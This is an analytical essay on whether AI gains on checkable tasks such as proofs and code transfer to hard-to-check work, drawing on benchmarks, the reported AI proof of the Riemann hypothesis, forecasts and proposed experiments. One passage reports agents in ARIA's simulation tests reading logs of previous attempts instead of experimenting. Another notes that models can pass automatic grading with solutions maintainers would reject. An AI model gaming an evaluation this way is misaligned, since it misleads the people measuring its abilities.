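Suppose a model's score on checkable tasks rises from 40 to 80 out of 100. It has gained 40 of a possible 60 points, or two thirds. If its score on hard-to-check tasks rises from 40 to 52, it has gained 12 of a possible 60 points, or one fifth. Dividing the second fraction by the first gives a ratio of 0.3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two kinds of skill improve equally, and a negative ratio would mean that the model got worse at the hard-to-check tasks.

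A participant in an online discussion proposed a measure of this kind, looked briefly for a published value and found none, and guessed that transfer was below 10%. A second participant preferred to measure how much more practice a model needs when it practises in a neighbouring area, and guessed three to ten times as much. For example, a model might learn to judge which of two proofs is clearer by solving more olympiad problems instead of by comparing proofs. The two guesses are not far apart if improvement is proportional to practice, because 10% transfer would then mean ten times as much practice.

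The participants also suggested habits that probably carry over, such as going back after a mistake, writing notes that will not cause confusion later, and reading the documentation before starting. A rule of thumb about where to put a function in a program presumably does not carry over.

Even with good data, the ratio would be hard to interpret, because outsiders don't know what a model has practised. For instance, Claude has been getting better at the video game Pokémon. According to the public broadcast of its games, it never trained on any Pokémon game, but the sceptic first assumed that companies train on any widely discussed test.

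The ratio also does not show what caused the improvement. In the example above, better pretraining alone might have raised the hard-to-check score from 40 to 50, in which case practice on checkable problems added only two of the 12 points. Separating the two effects requires comparing the model with a copy that has not practised on checkable problems.

The result also depends on the scale. If the score on a second hard-to-check task rises from 10 to 28, that is again one fifth of the gap, so the ratio is again 0.3. But the odds of success have risen 3.5-fold, compared with about 1.6-fold on the task where the score went from 40 to 52. Neither scale is obviously the right one. *General capability and capabilities generally* similarly argues that two popular graphs of AI progress, one a shallow straight line and the other a steep curve, are essentially the same picture with a different vertical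 axis, and that neither really measures capability.

### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models that had received extra training in reasoning. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics had not improved as much in other areas.

The researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also did well in other areas, while those trained to imitate written solutions often lost some of their general abilities. Huan and colleagues also divided the relative gain on other tasks by the relative gain on mathematics, so there are values broadly like the one the forum participant wanted.

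This is good evidence that practice on mathematics can help with other things, and that the training method matters a lot. The leading companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning, the method that transferred better. But a program could score the tests on the other tasks, which included science questions, programming, planning and following instructions. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence of transfer between fields than of transfer from checkable problems to hard-to-check ones.

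Toner notes that even before reasoning models existed, researchers had found that adding more code to the pretraining data improved performance on logical problems unrelated to code. She adds that nobody has a principled way to predict how far a skill will carry over.

### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this pattern to combine many benchmarks into a single scale. One general ability behind all the scores would explain the pattern, but the pattern would be much the same if every company trained its models on everything that benchmarks measure.

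The index also consists mainly of tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress on several measures sped up around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. It cautions that the same speedup may not have occurred on tasks whose answers are harder to check, and calls for more benchmarks outside programming and mathematics.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones like code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". In June 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord questioned whether there is a single curve.

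Anthropic's main figure for open-ended tasks is the share of programming sessions in which Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, this reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions. In one example, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting in about two hours. Nobody could have specified the steps for a task like this in advance, but the result was still easy to check, because people could see whether the crashes had stopped.

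A second measure comes closer to testing judgement. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. A copy of Claude that had been shown how the session ended then decided whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

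Anthropic points out that it chose moments when people had gone wrong, so these percentages do not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. They can still show change over time, but only roughly. With 129 moments, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 6 points, so a rise of 13 points is compatible with a true improvement of about 1 to 25 points.

These results show that several abilities improved during the same months. Anthropic would need a common scale to show that these abilities follow the same curve, and there is no obvious way to compare a 50-point gain in finished sessions with a 13-point gain in choosing next steps. The company also acknowledges that Claude still falls well short of people in choosing goals.

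One of Anthropic's experiments shows how success on a measurable problem can fail to carry over. Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and they designed all their own experiments. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. However, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

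### Choosing experiments with and without a visible score

Deciding which experiment to run next is a large part of scientific judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight new AI research problems, in areas such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. The tested model only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A second agent, always based on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported back. This cycle continued until the experiments had used 40 hours on a single high-end AI processor or five days had passed. Because the same agent did all the programming, differences in the results came mainly from the choice of experiments.

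The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem for comparison. Their main measure is

compute multiplier = (computing time the expert needed to reach a score) / (computing time the model needed to reach it).

A multiplier of 2 means, for example, that the model took 20 hours to reach the score an expert finished with after 40. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it took 14 months to double.

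The quality of the final result has improved much more slowly. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored speed and compared the scores at the end of each attempt, they found a doubling time of 14.6 months over the whole period and no acceleration. Models are rapidly getting faster at reaching an expert's result, but their ability to surpass it is growing more steadily.

All eight problems were checkable because each came with a clear, fast and reliable score. In a smaller experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn gave two models new versions of four of the problems. They told the models that a hidden score existed, but not how it was calculated. The table shows the compute multipliers.

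| | Score visible | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Newer model relative to older | 8 times | about 9.5 times |

Hiding the score cut both models' efficiency by half or slightly more. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see their scores, so the figures understate how well the models would compare with experts who could not.

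The last row is more relevant to transfer. Opus 5.0 was about eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 when both had access to the score, and its advantage was at least as large when neither did. This suggests that the whole improvement carried over to the less checkable version of the task, although the comparison covers only four problems.

But a hidden score is still an exact score, and in almost every attempt the models made up for not seeing it by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often built them from public data that matched its guess about the hidden data, and did better than Opus 4.5, which mostly reused part of its training data. A model can build such tests when it has a fair idea of what a good result looks like. Building a quick test of whether a line of research will still matter in ten years would be much harder. The comparison also doesn't show why Opus 5.0 did better, since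 Anthropic may have trained it on similar research tasks.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had a language model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by how far each departed from published methods. None contained a component missing from the existing literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The experts' submissions contained no such component either. About 72% of them combined published methods, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% modified a method. The result is not clear evidence of a limit on the models, because forty hours of computing on a set problem may leave little room for invention.

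The experts did have better judgement about evidence. In the attempts the researchers read, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether a gain was real. Practice on proofs would not teach this basic research habit, because a proof that passes the checker once will pass every time.

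Models are also improving only slowly at predicting the results of experiments. The researchers described 1,173 experiments to several models and asked what score each experiment would get. The models have closed about half the gap between guessing that the score will be the same as last time and making the best possible prediction. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by about October 2030.

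TasteVal leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, which may be the hardest part of research to check. Jaffe and Sherburn say that their trend would be too optimistic for research as a whole if the ability to choose problems improves more slowly.

### Judgement tasks and work inside companies

METR's tests of November 2026 covered both tasks with checkable answers and tasks that are hard to score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured time horizons, meaning the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. The time horizon was about one hour in March 2025. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach up to 27 hours, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. The models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower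 level.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes one of the harder-to-score tasks, in which models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Yet the article also reports that METR rates recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true only if the bar is lower than what METR's staff would consider useful.

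In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This weakness matters because developers want to use models as judges. Toner observes that people can often recognise good work they could not have produced. She says, for example, that she is a terrible designer but can tell a professional logo from an amateur one. Models trained using judges that lack this ability would learn to produce arguments that only seem good.

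Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends for such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up the company's own research and where their performance remains uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models.

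This pattern fits poorly with a simple version of Karpathy's account, because the agents did badly on complex code even though code is among the easiest kinds of work to check. Checkability affects how much a model can practise, but a checkable task can still be too long or too complicated for it.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal figures with the benchmarks. He uses time horizons for an 80% success rate instead of 50%, and estimates the horizons METR's tests would show for the models OpenAI and Google used. His estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as the one Google measured on its own work.

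A factor of 33 is about five doublings. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, models would take about 18 months to do as well on real work as they now do on benchmarks. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, and if models improve more slowly on real work, they will take longer.

Poor transfer is only one possible reason for the gap. Real tasks inside a company also have vaguer instructions than benchmark tasks, depend on what colleagues know, and take place in large, untidy systems. To measure how much of the gap is due to checkability, an experiment would have to vary checkability alone, as Jaffe and Sherburn did when they hid the score.

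### Whether models learn only what they practise

Reed makes the most general case against transfer, in an essay that he warns contains "bombastic claims". He argues that models become good at what they practise, and cites companies' behaviour as evidence. Developers pay for large numbers of practice environments, each of which can take an engineer a week to build and addresses one failure noticed in a leading model. If practice in one area improved everything else, Reed reasons, companies would not need to fix weaknesses one at a time.

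This is evidence that transfer is imperfect, but it could still be useful. Studying chemistry helps medical students, for example, even though they still have to study medicine. Similarly, if practice on checkable problems improved performance on other problems half as much as direct practice did, a company would still pay for direct practice.

Reed also argues that a check can reward the wrong thing. SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, tests whether models can fix real bugs. He reports that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading. The benchmark therefore exaggerates what models can do, but not necessarily how fast they improve. If maintainers always accepted half of the passing solutions, a rise from 40% to 80% on the benchmark would still mean that acceptable work had doubled, from 20% to 40%. The risk is that training will raise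 the share of solutions that pass while lowering the share of passing solutions that maintainers accept.

His third point is that some information does not exist yet. Nobody can work out in a data centre which of two products customers will prefer, because customers may not know until they have seen both. Reed concludes that an AI system can become good at business, politics or war only by taking part in them, which takes time. He compares this to playing a 12-hour board game. He prepares for weeks, but his plans fail almost at once.

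People face the same obstacle, so it doesn't separate human ability from the models'. It is a strong reason to doubt that AI could master every field in isolation, which is the claim Reed mainly argues against, but a weaker reason to doubt that skills from mathematics, such as keeping track of a long argument, would help a model that can take part in a field. For example, two equally inexperienced managers can learn from their mistakes at very different speeds.

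### Progress that a pass mark hides

Many researchers find that models' ideas for new experiments are not good enough to use, and that the same was true a year ago. But if an idea has to be very good to be of any use, the ideas could have improved steadily over that year without any of them becoming good enough.

One researcher showed how this could happen by asking AI models to reproduce a 2018 AI safety experiment. In the experiment, two players, one of whom is lying, argue about which digit an image shows. They take turns revealing pixels to a simple program that acts as the judge. The researcher gave 12 models spanning about three years three attempts each, and counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met.

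Before GPT-5, almost no attempt reproduced the experiment correctly, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. Some of the later attempts nearly succeeded. In one kind of failure, the program lacked a minus sign on the liar's turns, so the two players cooperated instead of competing.

As with the steps of a long solution, small gains on each requirement multiply. A model that meets each of 14 independent requirements 80% of the time meets all of them in about 4% of attempts. Raising the rate for each requirement to 99% increases that to about 87%. Someone who counts only complete successes would see almost no progress for years and then a rapid rise.

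The researcher also suggests that a task may look uncheckable only because the attempts are so bad. In 2023, no grader could have usefully ranked the attempts, because hardly any contained anything to reward. Once models began to produce partial solutions, a grader could use the same 14 requirements to tell better attempts from worse ones, and developers could have used those requirements for training. On this view, some work that now seems impossible to grade automatically will become gradable as models improve.

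The example is less representative than it may appear. The experiment already existed, so someone who had read the paper could list what a correct copy needed. Nobody can write such a list for a good idea that no one has had yet. Hidden progress can also be used to explain any lack of results, so that explanation is credible only where someone has measured the partial steps.

METR's ratings of AI-designed tests are a small step towards such a measurement, because they showed improvement even though METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

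## What evidence would settle the question, and why opinion fills the gap

Measurements like METR's are still rare for work that is hard to check, while AI systems keep producing new proofs. People who want to know how far AI's skill extends therefore rely heavily on the mathematical results, and they draw opposite conclusions from them, often without either side reasoning incorrectly.

### Why one proof persuades some people and not others

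Bayes' rule can be written in a form that suits a contest between two explanations, A and B:

new odds of A = old odds of A × (probability of the result if A is true) / (probability of the result if B is true).

View A is that AI has a general skill at hard problems, and view B is that its skill covers only those whose answers can be checked. The table shows how three results would change the beliefs of someone who starts out giving each view a 50% chance. The probabilities in the table and in the rest of this discussion of Bayes' rule are invented to show the arithmetic.

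| Result | Probability under A | Probability under B | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A famous proof | 0.6 | 0.5 | 55% |
| Success at a hard-to-check task | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% |
| Failure at that task | 0.4 | 0.9 | 31% |

The proof is weak evidence for A over B because it is almost as likely under B as under A. The result of the hard-to-check task is much stronger evidence, whether the system succeeds or fails.

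But someone else may think that a system with a narrow skill would be very unlikely to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and put 0.1 instead of 0.5 in the first row. The proof alone would then raise their estimate to 86%. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland seems to have thought along these lines in 2024. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that Sutherland said he would not want to meet an AI that could prove it, and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of people's problems. People disagree about how much a narrow skill can achieve, and the proof does not settle that.

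What people conclude from the evidence also depends on what they believed beforehand. A sceptic who gives general skill only a 10% chance would move to about 12% after the famous proof and to 40% after the hard-to-check success. This person would still be doubtful and would need more evidence of the better kind.

The same proof is strong evidence against a third explanation, that models mostly repeat solutions from their training data. Suppose someone considers all three explanations equally likely and gives the proof a probability of 0.01 if memorisation is right. After seeing the proof, they should put memorisation at about 1%, general skill at 54% and skill only on checkable problems at 45%. Someone can therefore be right that the proof discredited the sceptics, meaning those who suspected memorisation, while a sceptic who thinks the skill is limited to checkable problems can be right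 that it barely changed their own doubt. Aaronson was mocking the memorisation view when he joked in a title that the "stochastic parrots" had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

The tenth proof of a very hard theorem would be much weaker evidence than the first, because once a model has proved one, both explanations imply that it will probably prove others. Ten independent results, each 1.2 times as likely under general skill as under the alternative, would together raise a 50% probability of general skill to about 86%. Ten proofs by the same model would raise it by less, because they are not independent.

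### What outsiders cannot see

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, declined to choose between the explanations the day after OpenAI released its 722 papers in October. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence), or it could be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where answers can be checked, "with no generality whatsoever". He complained that OpenAI had not described the model's design, training or failure rate, or how it worked with Lean.

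This was a reasonable position, because the probabilities in the table depend on those facts. His complaint about the failure rate soon went out of date. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had reported that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and used about three hours of computing per result. They also noted that only the ten results with published prompts came with an account of the model's attempts, and that this account was a compressed summary, although OpenAI called it "reasoning traces". Neither the summary nor the figures describe how the model was trained.

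Whether the proofs by OpenAI's model show transfer depends mostly on how it was trained. Success would be the expected result of direct practice if the model had trained on millions of problems in Lean, but it would be a striking case of transfer if the model had practised mostly on other things.

A model may have been trained on material newer than its published training cutoff. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), a paper about a physics olympiad, explains that the cutoff usually refers to pretraining. The developer may add newer material in later stages, so an exam is only certain to be new to a model if the exam came out after the model did.

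Prompts can contain part of the solution. *Mathematics and AI* (Goldberg, 2026) describes a typical prompt that has led models to solve difficult problems. It asks the model to solve problem X, "perhaps building on Y and Z", and to keep trying. Many of the year's solutions depended on finding the right earlier result, so a person who names Y and Z may already have done some of the hardest work. If the prompt names only X, the model has to find the earlier result itself.

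Even a fairly open developer can easily leave out failed attempts. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that for some problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by people, and that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. If a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts and someone can recognise a correct answer, the best of four attempts will be right 76% of the time.

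Costs are also hard to interpret. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* quotes a Forbes report in a way that readers could easily take to mean $2,000 in total for the ten August results, but OpenAI's limit applied to each result.

The Riemann proof is public, and anyone with a powerful computer can check its 17 million lines of Lean code, which Williams thinks is probably more than people have ever written in total. But the main public source on how Alpöge and Claude arrived at the proof is Alpöge's four-page note.

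### The record of confident predictions

When direct evidence is missing, people rely on expert judgement, but experts have a poor record of predicting what AI can do in mathematics. According to The Decoder, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI recalled a conference 18 months earlier where 80% of the mathematicians in the room thought that scaling could never enable language models to solve research problems. Leslie Ann Goldberg, who works on combinatorics and theoretical computer science at Oxford, writes that she did not predict the models' success and did not believe in it until she saw it herself at the end of July 2026.

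Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were years too late. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts, was 2035. Häggström adds that Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month earlier. Mowshowitz reports that the Metaculus estimate was still in the 2040s in July, but makes some allowance for forecasters who had not updated their numbers.

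An estimate of 2035 does not rule out 2026. If forecasters gave the proof a 50% chance of arriving within nine years, with the same chance each year until it arrived, they gave it about a 7% chance in the first year. One event with a 7% chance does not discredit a forecast, but nearly all of these forecasts were wrong in the same direction.

Claude did no better, giving a 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days and describing anything above 0.5% as "badly miscalibrated". Mowshowitz thinks its biggest error was ignoring the possibility that someone was asking because a proof already existed.

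Optimists have made large mistakes too, especially about work that involves more than a checkable task. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five or perhaps ten years. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ them. AI has become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss doubtful cases with other doctors and take responsibility for the result.

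A more recent forecast may also be too optimistic. In the week or so after the Riemann announcement, a betting market's probability that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz thought the old price had been too low but the new one was an overreaction.

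Some optimistic predictions were right. In 2019, when the language model GPT-2 could not reliably count past five, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a very similar program with a thousand times more data and computing power would learn to add large numbers. Häggström quotes this prediction to show how much Alexander foresaw from a very weak model.

The mistaken predictions so far fit the view that AI is skilled only at checkable problems, because people underestimated it on theorems and overestimated it on a profession. But this is weak evidence, because people remember and repeat the most embarrassing predictions, which is another selection effect, and Hinton was talking about image-reading systems, not language models.

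The wording of a prediction also affects what we can learn from it. Goldberg wrote in September 2026 that "really deep problems, of the sort that AI cannot yet approach", would probably take decades. AI resolved the Riemann hypothesis two months later, but she could reply that it was evidently a problem AI could approach. Her definition excludes any problem that AI solves, so no AI solution can count against the forecast.

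Banks (2026) made a more testable claim in *The illusion of thinking*, writing in April that when current models meet a really new problem, "they hit the wall and stop". A month later, OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) had made a narrower claim in January. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expected language models to become good at deduction, which means drawing conclusions from given premises. He argued that they could not do what he calls abduction, which means inventing a new hypothesis to explain something, as Einstein did when he formed the premises of general relativity. The year's proofs are compatible with his view, since mathematicians had already supplied the statements and the axioms. To test the claim, someone would have to withhold the premises from the model.

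### Models that have not read the answer

Gowers wanted to experiment on models shielded from the literature, so that their best ideas could not have come from it. He suggests giving models weaker than the latest ones a carefully designed set of problems and looking at what the problems they solve have in common. He also wonders whether a model would work more like a human if its training penalised it for exploring too many dead ends or for taking the answer from the literature.

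An AI company could run this experiment, as could a university group with enough computing power. The zero experiment by Zeng and colleagues was a small version, but nobody seems to have done it with research-level mathematics. One obstacle is that important methods spread into textbooks and later papers. Deleting only the paper that introduced a method leaves those other sources in place, but deleting them too may remove so much background that the model can't solve anything in the area. A success would therefore be much easier to interpret than a failure.

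Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested a simpler test in February 2026. He would train a model only on text from before 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said current systems clearly could not do it.

Several people have now tried something similar, and *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarises a *Nature* article about their attempts. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He gave it a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It did not develop the idea, and it failed in most cases.

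The largest such model that its makers knew of in April 2026 was talkie, with 13 billion weights and a training set of 260 billion tokens from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes how difficult it is to keep later text out of the training set. Library records misdate some books, and some old books have modern introductions. The makers' filter missed enough later text that the model learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. They also had to train it to hold a conversation, and using Claude to mark its answers brought in more modern influence.

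Researchers can at least estimate how much text from after a model's cutoff date has leaked into its training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a set of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If a model correctly answers a question about an event after its cutoff date, its training data probably included later text. Correct answers about earlier events indicate some knowledge of history, but they don't rule out a leak, because the answers may come from modern books about those events.

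Bad scans are another problem. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70%.

These models have failed to rediscover modern physics, but they are so weak that they would probably have failed whether or not language models can in principle make such discoveries. If the chance of failure is 99% when they can and 100% when they cannot, a failure barely changes the odds. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That would be a better test, though the model would still be far less capable than the systems that produced the proofs of 2026.

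Zahavy argues that the difficulty lies in forming the premises. To test this, researchers could give one copy of a historical model only the observations, and another copy both the observations and the premises of general relativity. If only the second copy could derive the theory, Zahavy would be right. Hla's lift was a partial version of this test, because a thought experiment already contains some of the insight.

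张 also describes an experiment by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues that uses no historical text. They trained an orbital mechanics model on many imaginary planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, then checked whether it had learned the law of gravity. Instead of one law, it produced a different, wrong law for each system. The model was specialised, so the result is weak evidence about what a system like Claude would do with the same data. Mullainathan was more impressed by the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. He called it real conceptual progress because the model that produced it had introduced some small new abstractions, although it still combined ideas that were already in the literature.

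### New papers, disguised discoveries and invented worlds

Training a new model is expensive, so other researchers have looked for material that existing models cannot have seen. *InquiTree* (2026) describes tests of AI agents on the steps of scientific investigations taken from 30 papers, some published before each model's training cutoff and some after. The agents did worse on the newer papers. The paper concludes that models are good at retrieving and combining knowledge but cannot yet advance science on their own.

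Part of that gap may have other causes. The newer papers may be harder, and some of the cutoff dates are estimates. If developers had added newer material in later training, the true gap would be larger than the one in the paper. Thirty papers are too few to separate these effects. But anyone with access to a new model can repeat the test on it, at a small fraction of the cost of a historical model.

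*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead disguises old discoveries by rewriting each one as a puzzle without the terms of its field, then asks a model to solve it. This method can be used with the strongest models available, but a model may recognise a famous idea under a new description. A failure would therefore be more informative than a success, which is the reverse of tests with the historical models.

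If a test uses a newly invented world, no writing about that world can have leaked into a model's training data. In June 2026 the British research agency ARIA (2026) described tests in which agents explore a hidden simulation and must work out its rules. In one test, each model has three runs per world and only the best one counts, which makes unreliable models look better than they are. In another, each model gets 50 attempts, so the researchers can also see how its performance varies and how it fails.

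In ARIA's early runs, inventing a world was not enough to keep the answers secret. Agents that could see old logs or shared folders sometimes tried to read about previous attempts instead of experimenting. That is a reasonable way to look for the answer, but it makes the measurement unreliable.

These simulations test whether a model can find rules that nobody has written down, which comes closer to Zahavy's "jump" than proving a stated theorem does. But a program can score the answer against the rules, so success would not show that the skill extends to work that is hard to check.

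### Experiments that the companies are best placed to run

The most direct test of transfer would compare two copies of a leading model that differ only in their later training. One copy would practise on mathematics and programming as usual, and the other would not. Experts would then judge legal opinions, research plans and historical arguments from both, without knowing which copy had written which. If the first copy did clearly better, practice on checkable problems would be the cause.

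Companies already have the shared starting point for this comparison because, according to *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, they commonly build several released models on one pretrained model. They would still have to pay for a large training run that left out some of the most useful material, and then pay the experts. Huan and colleagues made a similar comparison with a small public model, but programs could score most of their tests. No company has published such a comparison for a leading model, although any of them may have run one privately.

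A cheaper experiment would leave a single field out of the practice a model gets after pretraining. A company could exclude contract drafting, for example, and measure whether the model's contracts still improve as it practises other things. This would show how far practice spreads to neighbouring work, but not what happens when a field is absent from pretraining, because the model would already have read many contracts.

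Levine and colleagues have run a small experiment of that second kind, using text from before 1931, which contains no programs in modern programming languages. They trained pairs of identically designed models, one on the old text and the other on the modern web, and tested them on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Each prompt included a few Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts per exercise.

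The historical models did far worse than their modern counterparts, though they improved slowly as they got larger. Their correct solutions were all either one-line programs or small changes to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. The model had to write the decoding function, and did so by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse operations. It might, but a model could also make a one-character change like this by luck in 100 attempts.

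Running an older model on a newly solved problem, as Hoel asked, would cost even less, and outsiders can do it whenever the models are public. These comparisons would show which improvements in mathematics are real. Full solve rates, which count failures as well as successes, would show how reliable a model is at a given kind of problem, but only the companies can supply them for unreleased models. OpenAI's October figures and challenges such as First Proof show that people can collect such rates. However, neither kind of evidence can distinguish general skill from skill at problems that are easy to check unless the tests also include problems that are hard to check.

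Marcus's claim about human help with the Riemann proof could be tested in a similar way. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have found the proof without a brilliant mathematician. Alpöge's own account supports the claim that his help mattered, but not that it was indispensable. Anthropic could give the same model the problem and the literature as it stood on 6 October, without Alpöge's guidance. A success would show that Marcus was wrong, provided the model had not been trained on anything about the later proof. A few failures would show much less, because the company could always have spent more.

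### Writing predictions down first

The easiest test is to say in advance what each view implies, and anyone can do it. Marcus called the Riemann proof "genuinely amazing", but added that, as he had predicted in 2024, automatic checking had helped mathematics more than other fields. That prediction has held up well so far. But Häggström recalls that in September 2024 Marcus also accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus underestimated how far AI would get in mathematics.

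A useful prediction would give the probability of a specific result by a specific date. For example, someone who thinks AI skill is general might give a 60% chance that, by the end of 2027, a panel of historians will prefer AI essays to those of established scholars in a blind comparison. Someone who thinks it is narrow might give 10%. If the panel prefers the AI essays, the second person will have to change their mind more, and neither can decide afterwards that the test was irrelevant.

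One question would prove little, since an event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten. Over a list of questions, the forecasters can be scored, commonly with the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 10% to something that happened scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 on that question, while one who gave 60% scores 0.16.

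Metaculus already records forecasts like this for events such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasts about hard-to-check work would help most, but people would first have to agree on who should judge it.

Writing predictions down also limits arguments about how difficult a problem was. After the Riemann proof, someone suggested that a problem solved sooner than expected may simply have been easier than expected. According to Häggström, Nate Soares, who warns about the dangers of advanced AI, conceded the point but replied that far more efficient AI methods might also turn out to be "easier than expected" to find. If experts misjudged the Riemann hypothesis so badly, their opinion that some other problem is safely out of reach deserves less trust, though this does not show that those methods are easy to find.

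### Where opinion begins

Marcus and Eliezer Yudkowsky reacted to the Riemann proof in nearly opposite ways. Marcus compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which he regards as brute force that led to little else. Yudkowsky saw it as the warning sign people had named in advance, and Mowshowitz quotes his comparison with a company that has enriched uranium part of the way to weapons grade.

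Yet both expect the skill to appear where results can be checked automatically. Marcus is thinking of biology, business and robotics, where checking is difficult, while Yudkowsky is thinking of AI research, where he considers it possible. Both could be right. How much of AI research can be checked automatically, and how well models do at the rest, are factual questions that tests such as TasteVal have begun to address.

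Marcus also points out that Alpöge and Claude depended on Lean and on Mathlib, a library that many people spent years building and that has no equivalent in medicine. This is a strong point about the Riemann proof. It applies less clearly to the unit distance problem, where OpenAI's model wrote an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical prose and the Lean version came later. OpenAI may still have used Lean in training that model, but only the company knows whether it did.

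He also notes that the proof hardly changed traders' valuation of Anthropic, and quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn as saying that solving the Riemann hypothesis does not help anyone negotiate a contract. The valuation reflects what traders expect the company to earn. A model could have a very general skill and still earn little if competitors offered the same thing cheaply, so the small change in valuation is weak evidence about generalisation.

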